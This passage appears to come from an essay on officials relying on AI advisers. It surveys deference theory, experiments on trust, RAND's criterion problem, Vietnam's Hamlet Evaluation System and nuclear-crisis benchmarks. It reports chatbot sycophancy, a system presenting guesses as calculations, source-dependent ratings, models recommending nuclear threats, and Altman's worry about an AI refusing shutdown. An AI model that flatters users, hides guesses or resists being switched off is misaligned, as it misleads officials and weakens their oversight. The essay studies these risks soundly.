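Examinations encourage officials to trust an adviser on matters the examinations did not test. According to *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, examiners at the college, which trains senior officers, questioned ChatGPT on strategy and military culture and gave it an A-minus for strategic thinking, use of the course's concepts, and communication. Google's Gemini earned the same grade that afternoon. An officer can do well in all three categories and still recommend a strategy that fails. *Responsibly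 Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* describes another system, Donovan, which the college used in a week-long war game in May 2025. If a planner asked it to calculate how long a troop movement would take, it guessed from its database. A general reading its fluent answer would have had no way to tell that it contained a guess. Many systems can now avoid this fault by running a program to do the calculation.

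For many of the decisions ministers make, advisers have no track record. A tax authority can find out how many of the returns a program flagged were fraudulent. Nobody could test McNamara's missile force this way, because the war in his analysts' calculations never happened. The generals had no record in nuclear war either, so the analysts' lack of one is no reason to prefer the generals. In such cases the official cannot rely on a track record and has to judge the advisers' reasons as well as she can.

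Officials can often tell when the system errs, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. A transport official who could not draw up a national rail timetable can still see when one puts two trains at the same platform at the same time. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In other cases they can increase it, perhaps because an explanation the reader can't test mostly just adds persuasive text.

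Even if both premises are true of every official, the conclusion can fail for a group of them. Suppose fifteen ministers vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 95 per cent of the time. If all fifteen instead adopt the answer of a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, each minister improves from 70 to 90 per cent, but the cabinet drops from 95 to 90. Real ministers read the same briefings and newspapers, so their mistakes overlap, and a cabinet with enough overlap would do better to follow the system. The amount of overlap is therefore worth knowing before ministers all start relying on the same system.

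Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno discuss the risk that people who rely on the same system will all make the same mistake. They call it algorithmic monoculture, a term from earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They don't think it is inevitable, because people may use different models, ask different questions or distrust the answers. The risk matters most where one mistake makes another harder to repair. If a hundred towns prepare for floods on their own judgement and thirty get it wrong, the other seventy can send pumps. A shared system might reduce the average number of failures to ten by being right for every town nine times in ten, but the other time all hundred would fail and none could send pumps.

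Value judgments raise a different problem. A system may be better than any minister at estimating how many lives each of two flood barriers would save and what each would cost. But it can't have a better record on how much the public should pay to save a life, because no later event will show which answer was correct. The air strike raised the same problem, because somebody had to decide that a wrongful strike was twenty times as bad. Officials can defer on the facts and make the value judgments themselves when the advice separates the two, but it often arrives as a single recommendation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that users who take such output for neutral information may adopt values that came from the model's training.

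Finally, people lose skills that they do not practise. Lange worries that specialists who always defer will simply pass on the machine's decisions and will no longer be able to challenge them. This loss of skill would not refute the argument's premises and would in fact make them truer. If the official's own accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent because she has stopped working problems out, she has even more reason to follow the system next time, and less chance of recognising the ten cases in which her news should have changed the answer. We lack good evidence on how fast this happens to people who use language models, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that systematic study of the matter is almost entirely absent. However, *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent work in which fluent assistance left people feeling that they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

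### Preemption and total evidence

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once they have found a more reliable authority. Zagzebski defends the preemption view, on which the authority's judgement replaces those reasons. Suppose someone expects a dry afternoon because the sky is blue, and then reads a forecast of rain from a meteorologist with a far better record. On this view, she should stop counting the blue sky as evidence, since the meteorologist has presumably seen it too. Lange sets out a version of the preemption view for AI systems but rejects it in favour of a total evidence view, which treats the system's output as a weighty reason to add to the user's own.

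The two views often recommend the same thing. The table again assumes a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, and ministers who are each right 70 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes.

| Who decides | Ignoring the system | Following the system | Weighing it with their own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minister | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| A majority of fifteen ministers | 95% | 90% | 97% |

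When one minister correctly weighs the system's answer against her own, she always ends up choosing the system's, so she might as well have deferred. A cabinet of fifteen does best if each minister forms an opinion alone and the group then counts the system's answer as two extra votes, because full deference would discard the information in the ministers' own opinions. Preemption, which means letting the system's answer replace one's own judgment, is therefore good advice for a lone official with an ordinary hunch but not for a cabinet.

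Lange raises three objections to preemption, which differ in strength. One is that an authority may have missed something the layperson knows, and that an AI's impressive record encourages users to assume it has already considered everything they could add. An official who has news the adviser lacks is in this position, so the objection does count against replacing one's own reasons entirely.

He also argues that preemption traps people in corrupt communities, whose members have learned to trust the wrong authorities. AI systems make this worse, in his view, because they shape what people see and give no sign of hesitation or doubt when they fail. A defender of preemption can answer that this objection is about choosing a bad authority, and that someone in a corrupt community who weighs all the evidence herself will still be relying on corrupt evidence. The point about hesitation fits an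 image classifier better than a current chatbot, which will list reasons and doubts if a user asks, although these may not be what produced the answer.

Lange's remaining objection is that a doctor who adopts an opaque diagnosis gives up her own grounds for belief and gets none in return. But an adviser's good record is a reason to believe it. Sailors had reason to expect a storm when the barometer fell, even if they knew nothing about air pressure. The doctor does lose her understanding of the case, which she will need if the patient gets worse.

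Lange's rule is closer to preemption than his argument suggests. The user withholds or reconsiders deference if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise she defers. Someone who believes in preemption could accept the first three conditions, because they all bear on whether the source deserves trust. The dispute is about the fourth, the user's independent reasons. Lange recommends, as one option, that she give a chatbot the missing fact and ask again. But she still has to notice that the fact matters, which takes some of the understanding that constant deference erodes.

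He concludes that few current AI systems meet the conditions for deference, though medical imaging programs come close when they have passed rigorous clinical trials and work on a narrow task. Models have improved since he wrote, but a minister's questions are seldom that narrow, and there is usually no equivalent of a clinical trial to consult.

### Experiments on following and ignoring advice

Experiments have found that some people trust AI too much, while many ignore advice they should have taken. Fears about AI in government are mostly about the first problem.

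In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct, and whether the cadets read that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from a 2022 survey, in which Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

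When the AI gave wrong advice about a picture clear enough to check, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both. Kahn and colleagues describe over-trust in the AI across the full survey of 9,000 as following a Dunning-Kruger-like pattern, after the finding that people who know only a little about a subject tend to overrate their understanding of it.

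Kahn and colleagues suspect that training made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right. The civilians got 52 per cent, about what they would score by guessing. The gap in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, and knowledge of AI.

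They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overestimates how often people turned down good advice. The civilian figure comes from 1,592 trials, roughly the total number of clear pictures with AI advice that 702 people would have seen. It therefore seems to include cases where the advice merely confirmed the first answer, and anyone who was already right and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. The design may also have made people more stubborn than they would be at work. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely on a machine less if they must decide before they see its recommendation, and an official who starts from a chatbot's finished draft has not decided first.

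*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides clearer evidence, from Israel, that people under-use machine advice. It reports two experiments in which 2,015 military personnel worked with a close copy of a real AI system for choosing targets. The researchers set out to test fears of automation bias but instead found strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system reduced the aversion. Some of this reluctance may have been justified. If a wrongful strike is far worse than a wrongful delay, an officer should not follow a machine's advice just because it is usually right.

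The same paper mentions reports that operators of Lavender, a system that proposed targets in Gaza, approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, pointed out the contrast and wondered whether people had behaved differently because researchers were watching them. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the important deference took place when commanders wrote the rules, and an experiment on individual operators would not detect it.

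Ignoring good advice can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own judgement.

The best-known experiments on civil servants, published by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in 2023 in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, date from before chatbots were common in government offices. They ran three studies in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants; those in the third were civil servants. They found no automation bias, meaning that participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second study, participants showed selective adherence,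 following advice when it matched a stereotype about a group and disregarding it when it didn't, whether it came from a human or an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert.

Selective adherence would be easy to miss. An office that accepts 60 per cent of a system's recommendations may look healthily sceptical even if its staff accept the ones that suit their prejudices and override the rest. People also defer to avoid extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI.

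Comparable evidence about officials who consult language models is scarce. Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. The survey measured what officers think they would trust, which may differ from what they would do with a recommendation in a crisis. An article in War Room (2024), the Army War College's online journal, describes a war game in which an AI system advised twenty-three two-star generals, and calls the system extremely effective. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, are more cautious, describing the effect of generative AI on human thinking and decisions as unexplored even after the Army had tried it in exercises for several years.

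### Kristersson's second opinions and Altman's president

In an interview published in August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI, if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes his questions in translation: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, and said that other members of the cabinet used AI in their daily work. His spokesman added that no security-sensitive information went into the tools and that the prime minister used them only to get a rough idea.

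Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI ethics at Umeå University, replied that relying on AI for simple things leads to overconfidence in it, and that Swedes "didn't vote for ChatGPT". Mathias Sundin, a member of Sweden's AI Commission, thought Kristersson had used the tools correctly. The controversy does not seem to have ended Kristersson's career, since parliament confirmed him for a second term on 30 November 2026 (Cole, 2026, *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*).

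Kristersson described asking whether one should think the complete opposite, which is a request for arguments rather than deference. A second opinion can be useful even from an adviser who is no better than the first. Suppose his civil servants are right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, a chatbot is also right about 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 68 cases out of 100 and be right in 64 of those, or 94 per cent. In the other 32, either is equally likely to be right, and he knows that those questions need more work. But if the civil servants wrote their advice with the help of the same chatbot, the two opinions will nearly always match, and he will be 94 per cent confident in answers that are right about 80 per cent of the time.

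An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) took Kristersson's habit as a sign that a warning from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, might already be coming true. Altman gave the warning on 22 July 2025 at a conference on bank regulation, when an audience member asked what kept him up at night. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he feared that an enemy might misuse superintelligence and that an AI might refuse to let people switch it off. He also described a third possibility, which he found harder to imagine, where nobody means any harm. In this scenario, a future ChatGPT becomes so capable that the president of the United States cannot do better than to follow its recommendation, despite being unable to understand it. Altman said that following it "might be the right decision in any individual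 case", but that society would have handed over a significant part of its decision-making to a system it did not fully understand.

Following an adviser that officials cannot check goes well beyond asking for a second opinion, and also beyond using AI heavily. In a BlackRock summit recording transcribed by Rev, Altman asked when the president of a major country could no longer do the job without making heavy use of AI. Such a president might still understand and reject what the AI recommends.

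Altman supported his warning with chess. He said that after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human and a computer together played better than either alone, but within two or three months computers were so strong that the human only made things worse. The change took much longer than that. In 2005, eight years after Kasparov's defeat, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. But his general point is correct, and the argument for full deference works almost perfectly in chess, because programs have played millions of games, the rules define winning, and a human who overrides the machine nearly always makes a worse move. A president has no such record to go on, and much of the job is deciding what should count as success.

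Altman's worry would remain even if those difficulties disappeared. He grants that the president may be right to follow the advice every time but still objects to the result, so better accuracy would not resolve his objection. He did not explain how a president who is right to follow each recommendation could also be right to stop. At the same event, he said that government had to embrace the technology. He also called ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors, but said he would not want to entrust his own health to it without a human doctor involved. The track-record argument implies that this is a mistake unless the doctor can catch the model's errors. Altman did not give that reason, and suggested that he might be old-fashioned.

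## How advice distorts decisions: the choice of measure and the wish to please

An adviser can mislead an official even when every calculation is correct. In the example of supplying troops overseas, the recommendation depended on the choice of measure. An adviser can also mislead by selecting true facts that please the person asking, which is a common complaint about chatbots.

### The criterion problem

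The RAND economists Charles Hitch, who later became McNamara's comptroller, and Roland McKean called the choice of measure the "criterion problem" in their 1960 book *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*. Analysts use something they can count in place of national security. This substitute usually matches national security up to a point, and people then forget that the two are different.

Hitch and McKean were wary of ratios, including the popular ratio of effectiveness to cost. A small missile force that destroys 10 targets for $10 million destroys one target per million dollars. A large force that destroys 200 targets for $400 million destroys only half a target per million, so the ratio favours the small force. But if the enemy would be deterred only by the prospect of losing at least 150 targets, the small force would fail to deter it. Analysts can avoid this mistake by fixing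 either the budget or the task, though somebody still has to decide how big the budget or the task should be.

A measure can also suit one office but not the government as a whole. A naval command that measures its success by the number of submarines sunk has a reason to send its escorts hunting and leave merchant ships unprotected, even though the country wanted the submarines sunk to help those ships arrive.

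James Schlesinger, then at RAND and later secretary of defense, doubted in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967) that anyone would fully solve the problem. He thought analysts still had no adequate measure for most of the larger questions, and that any they found would remain partly subjective.

### Paxson's bombers

RAND had run into the criterion problem ten years before Hitch and McKean's book. Edwin Paxson's team ranked bombers by the damage they would do per dollar in a single strike, and ignored how little fissile material the country had for bombs. Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose $800 million buys either 400 slow bombers, 40 per cent of which reach their targets, or 100 fast ones, 80 per cent of which do. Each carries one bomb, and any bomber that reaches its target also gets home.

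| | 400 slow bombers | 100 fast bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on target in one strike | 160 | 80 |
| Bombs on target in one strike, if the country has only 100 bombs | 40 | 80 |
| Bombs on target in repeated strikes until no bombers are left | 267 | 400 |
| Crews lost in the first strike, with enough bombs for all | 240 | 20 |

By Paxson's measure, the slow bombers are twice as good as the fast ones. But if the country has only 100 bombs, the slow bombers are half as good, because 300 of them have nothing to carry. They also lose their lead in a long campaign, because the fast bombers survive to fly again and their total overtakes the slow bombers' total on the fifth strike. Paxson's team could not have discovered this by comparing more configurations, because they would have ranked those by the same measure.

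The Air Force pilots' preference for an advanced aircraft was probably partly professional vanity. But pilots also had a reason to ask how many crews would come back, and in the invented example that question would have led them to the better aircraft. Because they disliked the study's conclusion, they looked for faults in the study, which had serious ones.

RAND's mathematicians had already argued about how much a calculation should include. At a meeting in December 1946 that Hounshell describes, the Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks advised them to stay close to hard data, such as the number of weapons and their physical effects, because the results would get less reliable the further they went beyond it. Olaf Helmer of RAND wanted methods for deciding under uncertainty that would take human behaviour and circumstances into account. The group settled on an approach closer to Helmer's.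 Neither approach avoids the criterion problem, since analysts who keep to hard data may accurately measure things that don't matter much, and Helmer's methods require them to put numbers on things that nobody knows how to measure.

### Grading the hamlets of Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no front line, so American officials could not follow its progress on a map. From 1967 they used the Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded the small settlements where most South Vietnamese lived. Ctrl + All's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HAMLA) Files, 1967*, a guide to the surviving data, describes monthly records for each hamlet and village, with answers to questions about security, politics, and social and economic conditions.

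American advisers stationed in the country's districts filled in the forms, each grading the district he had come to improve. In the original version, an adviser graded each hamlet from A to E on eighteen indicators. Half covered security, such as nearby guerrilla activity, and half covered development, such as schools and clinics. Hamlets under communist control got a V instead. South Vietnam had more than 12,000 hamlets, so a typical adviser had to grade about fifty every month. Few advisers spoke Vietnamese well, and none could properly inspect fifty places in a month, so they relied heavily on what local officials told them.

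The overall grade was an average of the indicators, so it could mislead even if every entry was accurate. If an A counts as 5 points and an E as 1, a hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a B on all nine development indicators averages 3 points, which is a C. Officials counted A, B and C hamlets as relatively secure. People could therefore be counted as living in security because their hamlet had a good school and a new clinic, even if guerrillas were there at night.

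At the end of 1967, the system rated about two-thirds of the population as living in relatively secure places. A few weeks later, in the Tet offensive, communist forces attacked more than a hundred cities and towns. The grades may still have described the hamlets fairly, because the form covered conditions in the countryside and did not measure whether the enemy could attack a city. Officials had nonetheless treated the grades as a measure of who was winning the war.

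The Simulmatics Corporation examined the system for the Army and reported in May 1968 (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*). By 1970 the Americans had moved to a version in which advisers answered fixed questions and a computer worked out the scores. This left less room for wishful grading, but the computer now rounded decimal scores to whole grades, so two hamlets with almost identical scores could end up a grade apart. Planners who saw only the grades sent more air strikes against hamlets just below a cut-off than against those just above it. Communist activity then increased in the bombed hamlets.

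By the end of the war, defence leaders had lost faith in the whole effort to measure progress. They probably judged the hamlet data too harshly. The data could at least show where conditions were changing, though they were much less suited to assessing whether a president's strategy was working.

### Schlesinger on honest bias

Schlesinger regarded deceit as a permanent feature of bureaucratic life, but he argued that a very large part of all bias came from honest conviction, and that this kind did the most damage. An analyst who is sure of a conclusion pays more attention to the sources that support it, and an office tends to recruit people who agree with it. Finding more honest or more intelligent analysts would not solve the problem, since they can be just as sure of themselves. Biases may correct one another in argument when they conflict, but Schlesinger thought they too often favored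 the same side.

He also described how bad analysis gets past its reviewers. Subordinates select data that support their position, and superiors ask hard questions about the data only if they dislike the conclusion. The Air Force's treatment of Paxson fits this account. If his team had recommended the advanced bomber the pilots wanted, the missing fissile material might have attracted much less notice.

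Schlesinger's best example is a dam that the Bureau of Reclamation, which built dams in the American West, wanted at Marble Canyon on the Colorado River. The bureau calculated the costs by assuming a load factor of 80 per cent, meaning that the power station would produce 80 per cent of what it could at full power all year. After criticism, the bureau said the dam would instead back up other power supplies, and lowered the figure to 50 per cent. Most of a dam's cost is the same however much electricity it produces, so this change raises the cost of each unit by about 60 per cent (80 divided by 50 is 1.6). The dam might still have been a good investment, because power available at short notice is worth more, but nobody made the bureau redo its estimate to check.

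Advice can also rest on an assumption in place of an argument, as when the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep running three uranium enrichment plants that the armed forces no longer needed and store the product for power stations some fifteen years later. At 5 per cent interest, money tied up for fifteen years has to double to break even (1.05^15 is about 2.1). Schlesinger pointed out that the plan therefore made sense only if enrichment was going to cost at least twice as much by then. The commission itself expected the price of electricity, its main cost, to fall.

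Schlesinger also worried about what can happen when analysts apply the method properly. Land managers in the 1960s looked for the mix of uses, such as timber, grazing and recreation, that gave the greatest total benefit. An analyst who treats wilderness as one more use to balance against the others has already accepted that some amount of timber would justify a road through it. People who want to preserve the wilderness reject any such trade. The analyst can tell them what preservation would cost, but by reporting an "efficient" mix, the analyst settles the dispute while appearing only to calculate. This value judgment is easier to miss because costs are usually measured in dollars while benefits take many forms. Schlesinger warned that a study of costs and benefits could become a comparison of costs alone, which would probably favor the cheapest option.

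Enthoven defended the method by arguing that analysts should work in the open. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), he and his former Pentagon colleague K. Wayne Smith argued that good analysts state their data, assumptions and calculations so that people who dislike the conclusion can retrace the steps and show where they disagree. By this standard, the bureau's published load factor of 80 per cent was a point in the method's favour, because critics could see the figure and attack it. The generals' preference for an advanced bomber also implied a criterion, but it could not be tested because nobody had stated it.

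Openness helps expose hidden assumptions, as long as somebody has both the skill and a reason to check them. The services had a reason to check the draft memorandums that McNamara's office circulated, but Congress generally liked dams and had no such reason to question the case for them. Openness helps less with the wilderness, where both sides can follow every step of the calculation and still disagree about whether anyone should have done it. Schlesinger still gave analysis "two and a half cheers". He thought numbers made it harder to defend a programme on ideology alone, since everyone could see what it cost.

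### Who decides which themes exist

Officials who use language models to summarise documents face the same problem. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that AI systems often help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, as when a system represents a person's need as a predicted cost. A summary has a similar effect, because it sorts evidence under headings and leaves out whatever does not fit.

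Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge tested how much this depends on the method, as Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*. They searched for themes in 63 United Nations documents on artificial intelligence, published between 2017 and 2024, using four methods. First, five experts analysed the documents by hand. Second, a statistical program grouped words that tend to occur together into 14 rough topics, with no supporting quotations. Third, analysts used a customised version of GPT-4 that followed a written protocol. It labelled passages with 713 distinct codes, each tied to a quotation, and the analysts grouped the codes into 12 themes. Fourth, a script sent each document to a GPT model with fixed instructions, and the model produced 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes.

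Turobov and Coyle reduced the 57 themes to nine, using rules they wrote themselves. If one theme is "risks to workers" and another is "economic opportunity", a rule might keep them apart or merge them into "effects on employment". A minister who reads the merged version may never learn that some of the documents were warnings, even if all the quotations are genuine and the counts correct. Whoever writes the merging rules therefore has some of the power Paxson had when he chose damage per dollar, and may be a technician who does not think of it as power.

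All four methods still found the same core subjects, including human rights, security and international cooperation. The experts noticed unstated assumptions and implied connections that the software missed. The models dated from 2024, and one handled very long documents poorly, which newer models do better. Even with a more capable model, someone would still have to decide which distinctions a government ought to keep. Turobov and Coyle found no technical test for choosing among the methods, and recommend that a named official approve the one a department uses.

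### Advice that suits the listener

Paxson's team did nothing to please the Air Force. Chatbots, however, often flatter users and support their existing views, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. They learn it because companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, built a mathematical model of such an adviser. Their AI has more information than the person it advises, and it aims both to be accurate and to make that person feel well off. Unlike the adviser in the flood-defence example of cheap talk, who wanted more spending than the minister did, the AI favours no policy of its own. Its bias comes from the listener's wishes, because it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe.

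Egorov and Sonin show that a minister who knows about the tilt can subtract the predictable part but still learns less than she would from a neutral adviser, because the AI's messages also respond less to the facts. A simple example, with figures that are not theirs, shows why.

A minister hopes that her training scheme works. It has created either 10,000 jobs or none, with equal probability. She asks a chatbot about it once. The chatbot's wording varies, so the figure she takes from its answer also varies, with a standard deviation of 5,000. If the chatbot is neutral, her figure averages 10,000 when the scheme works and zero when it does not. She concludes that the scheme works if her figure is above 5,000, and she is right 84 per cent of the time.

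A chatbot that flatters the minister inflates good figures a little and bad figures a lot. Suppose the figure it gives her now averages 12,000 if the scheme works and 8,000 if it does not. A minister who knows this raises her dividing line to 10,000. But the two averages are now only 4,000 apart, and random variation often hides the difference, so she is right just 66 per cent of the time. A minister who trusts the chatbot keeps the line at 5,000 and is right 60 per cent of the time. When the scheme has failed, she believes it worked 73 per cent of the time. Allowing for the flattery therefore recovers only a quarter of the accuracy lost to it.

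Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice. Greater sophistication helps a listener interpret messages but can make the messages worse, perhaps because an adviser who expects listeners to discount what they hear exaggerates to compensate. The political distortion matters most when people's wishes and beliefs conflict. This is plausible, though it goes against the usual picture of an echo chamber. A minister who hopes her scheme works but fears it does not has more to gain from reassurance than one who is already sure it works.

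A large experiment had more encouraging results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how to forecast share prices and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either discussed the decision with a chatbot or decided alone. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a user's first inclination than against it. Yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they used the chatbot than when they decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to move people further apart.

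Users seem to have discounted the flattery they were used to and learned something from the rest of what the chatbot said. On questions with a correct answer, it made them somewhat more accurate. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their first inclination than people who used it less, which fits the idea that experience teaches users to discount flattery. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the two sides' views converged less but did not move further apart.

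These findings are compatible with Egorov and Sonin's model, even though Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users who expect a tilt can fully correct for it. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, whereas the loss in Egorov and Sonin's model is relative to a neutral adviser. In the training example, a minister with no advice would be right half the time, so even the flattering chatbot improves her judgement, though much less than a neutral one would. An experiment with a neutral chatbot as a third option would measure the loss in practice.

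People can also like an adviser without following its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a decision with a chatbot, another participant, or nobody. They preferred the chatbot's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when the decision had real consequences for them. Officials might behave differently, since many consult a chatbot to produce a document rather than to reach a decision.

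### Changing the name in the prompt

Training courses often tell officials to give a chatbot some context, such as which minister a briefing is for. In one AlgorithmWatch test of the effect of such details, the user asked a model to draft replies to the offices of two German politicians, which wanted help with a hearing on AI regulation. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported and said they wanted to acknowledge uncertainties. The model wrote that the evidence better supported strong regulation in its reply to Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, but caution about regulation in its reply to Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. It gave its confidence as medium in both replies.

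The party label may not have caused the contradiction. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, and Merz's office wrote that it worried about the burden on companies, so the model could have followed the stated opinions and ignored the names. The instructions also told it to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, which came close to asking it to please them. A fairer test would send the same email under both names. AlgorithmWatch calls its tests small and exploratory, and says that similar changes sometimes had no effect. The test can't separate the effect of the party from the effect of the stated opinion, but it is still useful as a warning, because real officials do mention their minister's opinions when they ask for a briefing.

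In another test, a model rated the strength of an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power. It scored the argument 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that the foundation was unlikely to have made this argument, and the researchers had in fact made up the attribution. But whether the foundation made the argument is a separate question from whether the argument is strong, and the model combined them in one score. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded a longtime opponent.

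*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi 2026) gives more detail on these ratings, which came from 26 runs with two older models. Michele Loi, who co-wrote AlgorithmWatch's article, normally had the model rate the same text under several names in one conversation, so its later ratings could depend on its earlier ones. In eight runs the ratings did not change. In another run, the rating for an argument to loosen Germany's limit on public borrowing rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the prompt named a politician known for opposing such a change.

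Loi then ran a better test, with a plan registered in advance, separate requests for each rating, and 2,976 usable ratings from newer and older systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average rating of 0.64 when the prompt named the College Republicans as its source, and 0.36 when it named the anti-war group CODEPINK. The choice of name made almost no difference for a civil-rights argument. The effect therefore depended on the combination of group and argument, which makes it hard for an official to predict or correct. Two of the six systems showed only small effects. Every version of the prompt named a source, so it is unclear whether the Republican name raised the score or the anti-war name lowered it.

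### Advice in simulated crises

Such errors matter more when the subject is war. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models what a government should do in 151 invented situations involving nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and repeated each prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

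The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of crisis answers. They recommended nuclear threats far more often, and the share of answers that chose either a threat or actual use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. That share averaged 31 per cent in advice to North Korea and 10 per cent in advice to the United States. When the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

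When a model gives different advice to North Korea, the advice may reflect what a North Korean listener would be expected to want, or it may reflect knowledge of North Korean strategy. Jensen and colleagues could not separate the two, because their scenarios had no correct answers. A quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which is some evidence of knowledge. The earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In the later nuclear scenarios, the United States got the most restrained advice. The two tests used different models and different choices, so an official cannot assume that a country bias found in one will appear in another.

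The models also gave inconsistent advice. All five answers to the same crisis prompt matched in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent some answers were nuclear and others were not. An official who asked once would see one confident recommendation and no sign that the next attempt might reverse it. Asking several times is an easy precaution, but it would not reveal a consistent bias. Google's Gemini gave the most consistent advice in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

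In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever accommodated the other side or withdrew. Framing again had a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. Because the models played leaders trying to win, these games are only indirect evidence of what they would recommend as advisers.

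The reason models might lean towards escalation is uncertain. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) suggests that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models may have learned this emphasis from their books. Nobody had tested this explanation when the paper appeared. If it is true, the models' bias would resemble Schlesinger's honest bias, because it would involve no wish to deceive.

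The nuclear benchmark also has a problem with its choice of measure. On arms control, its designers gave the models only two options, to cooperate with an agreement or not, and GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues then repeated a small sample of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions.

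## Lock-in: how a way of posing the question becomes hard to change

Lock-in occurs when a framing persists because it has become hard to replace, whatever its merits. Jensen and colleagues changed the answers on arms control by adding one option to a prompt. A government that has spent ten years budgeting, hiring and collecting data around the old list of options cannot add one as easily.

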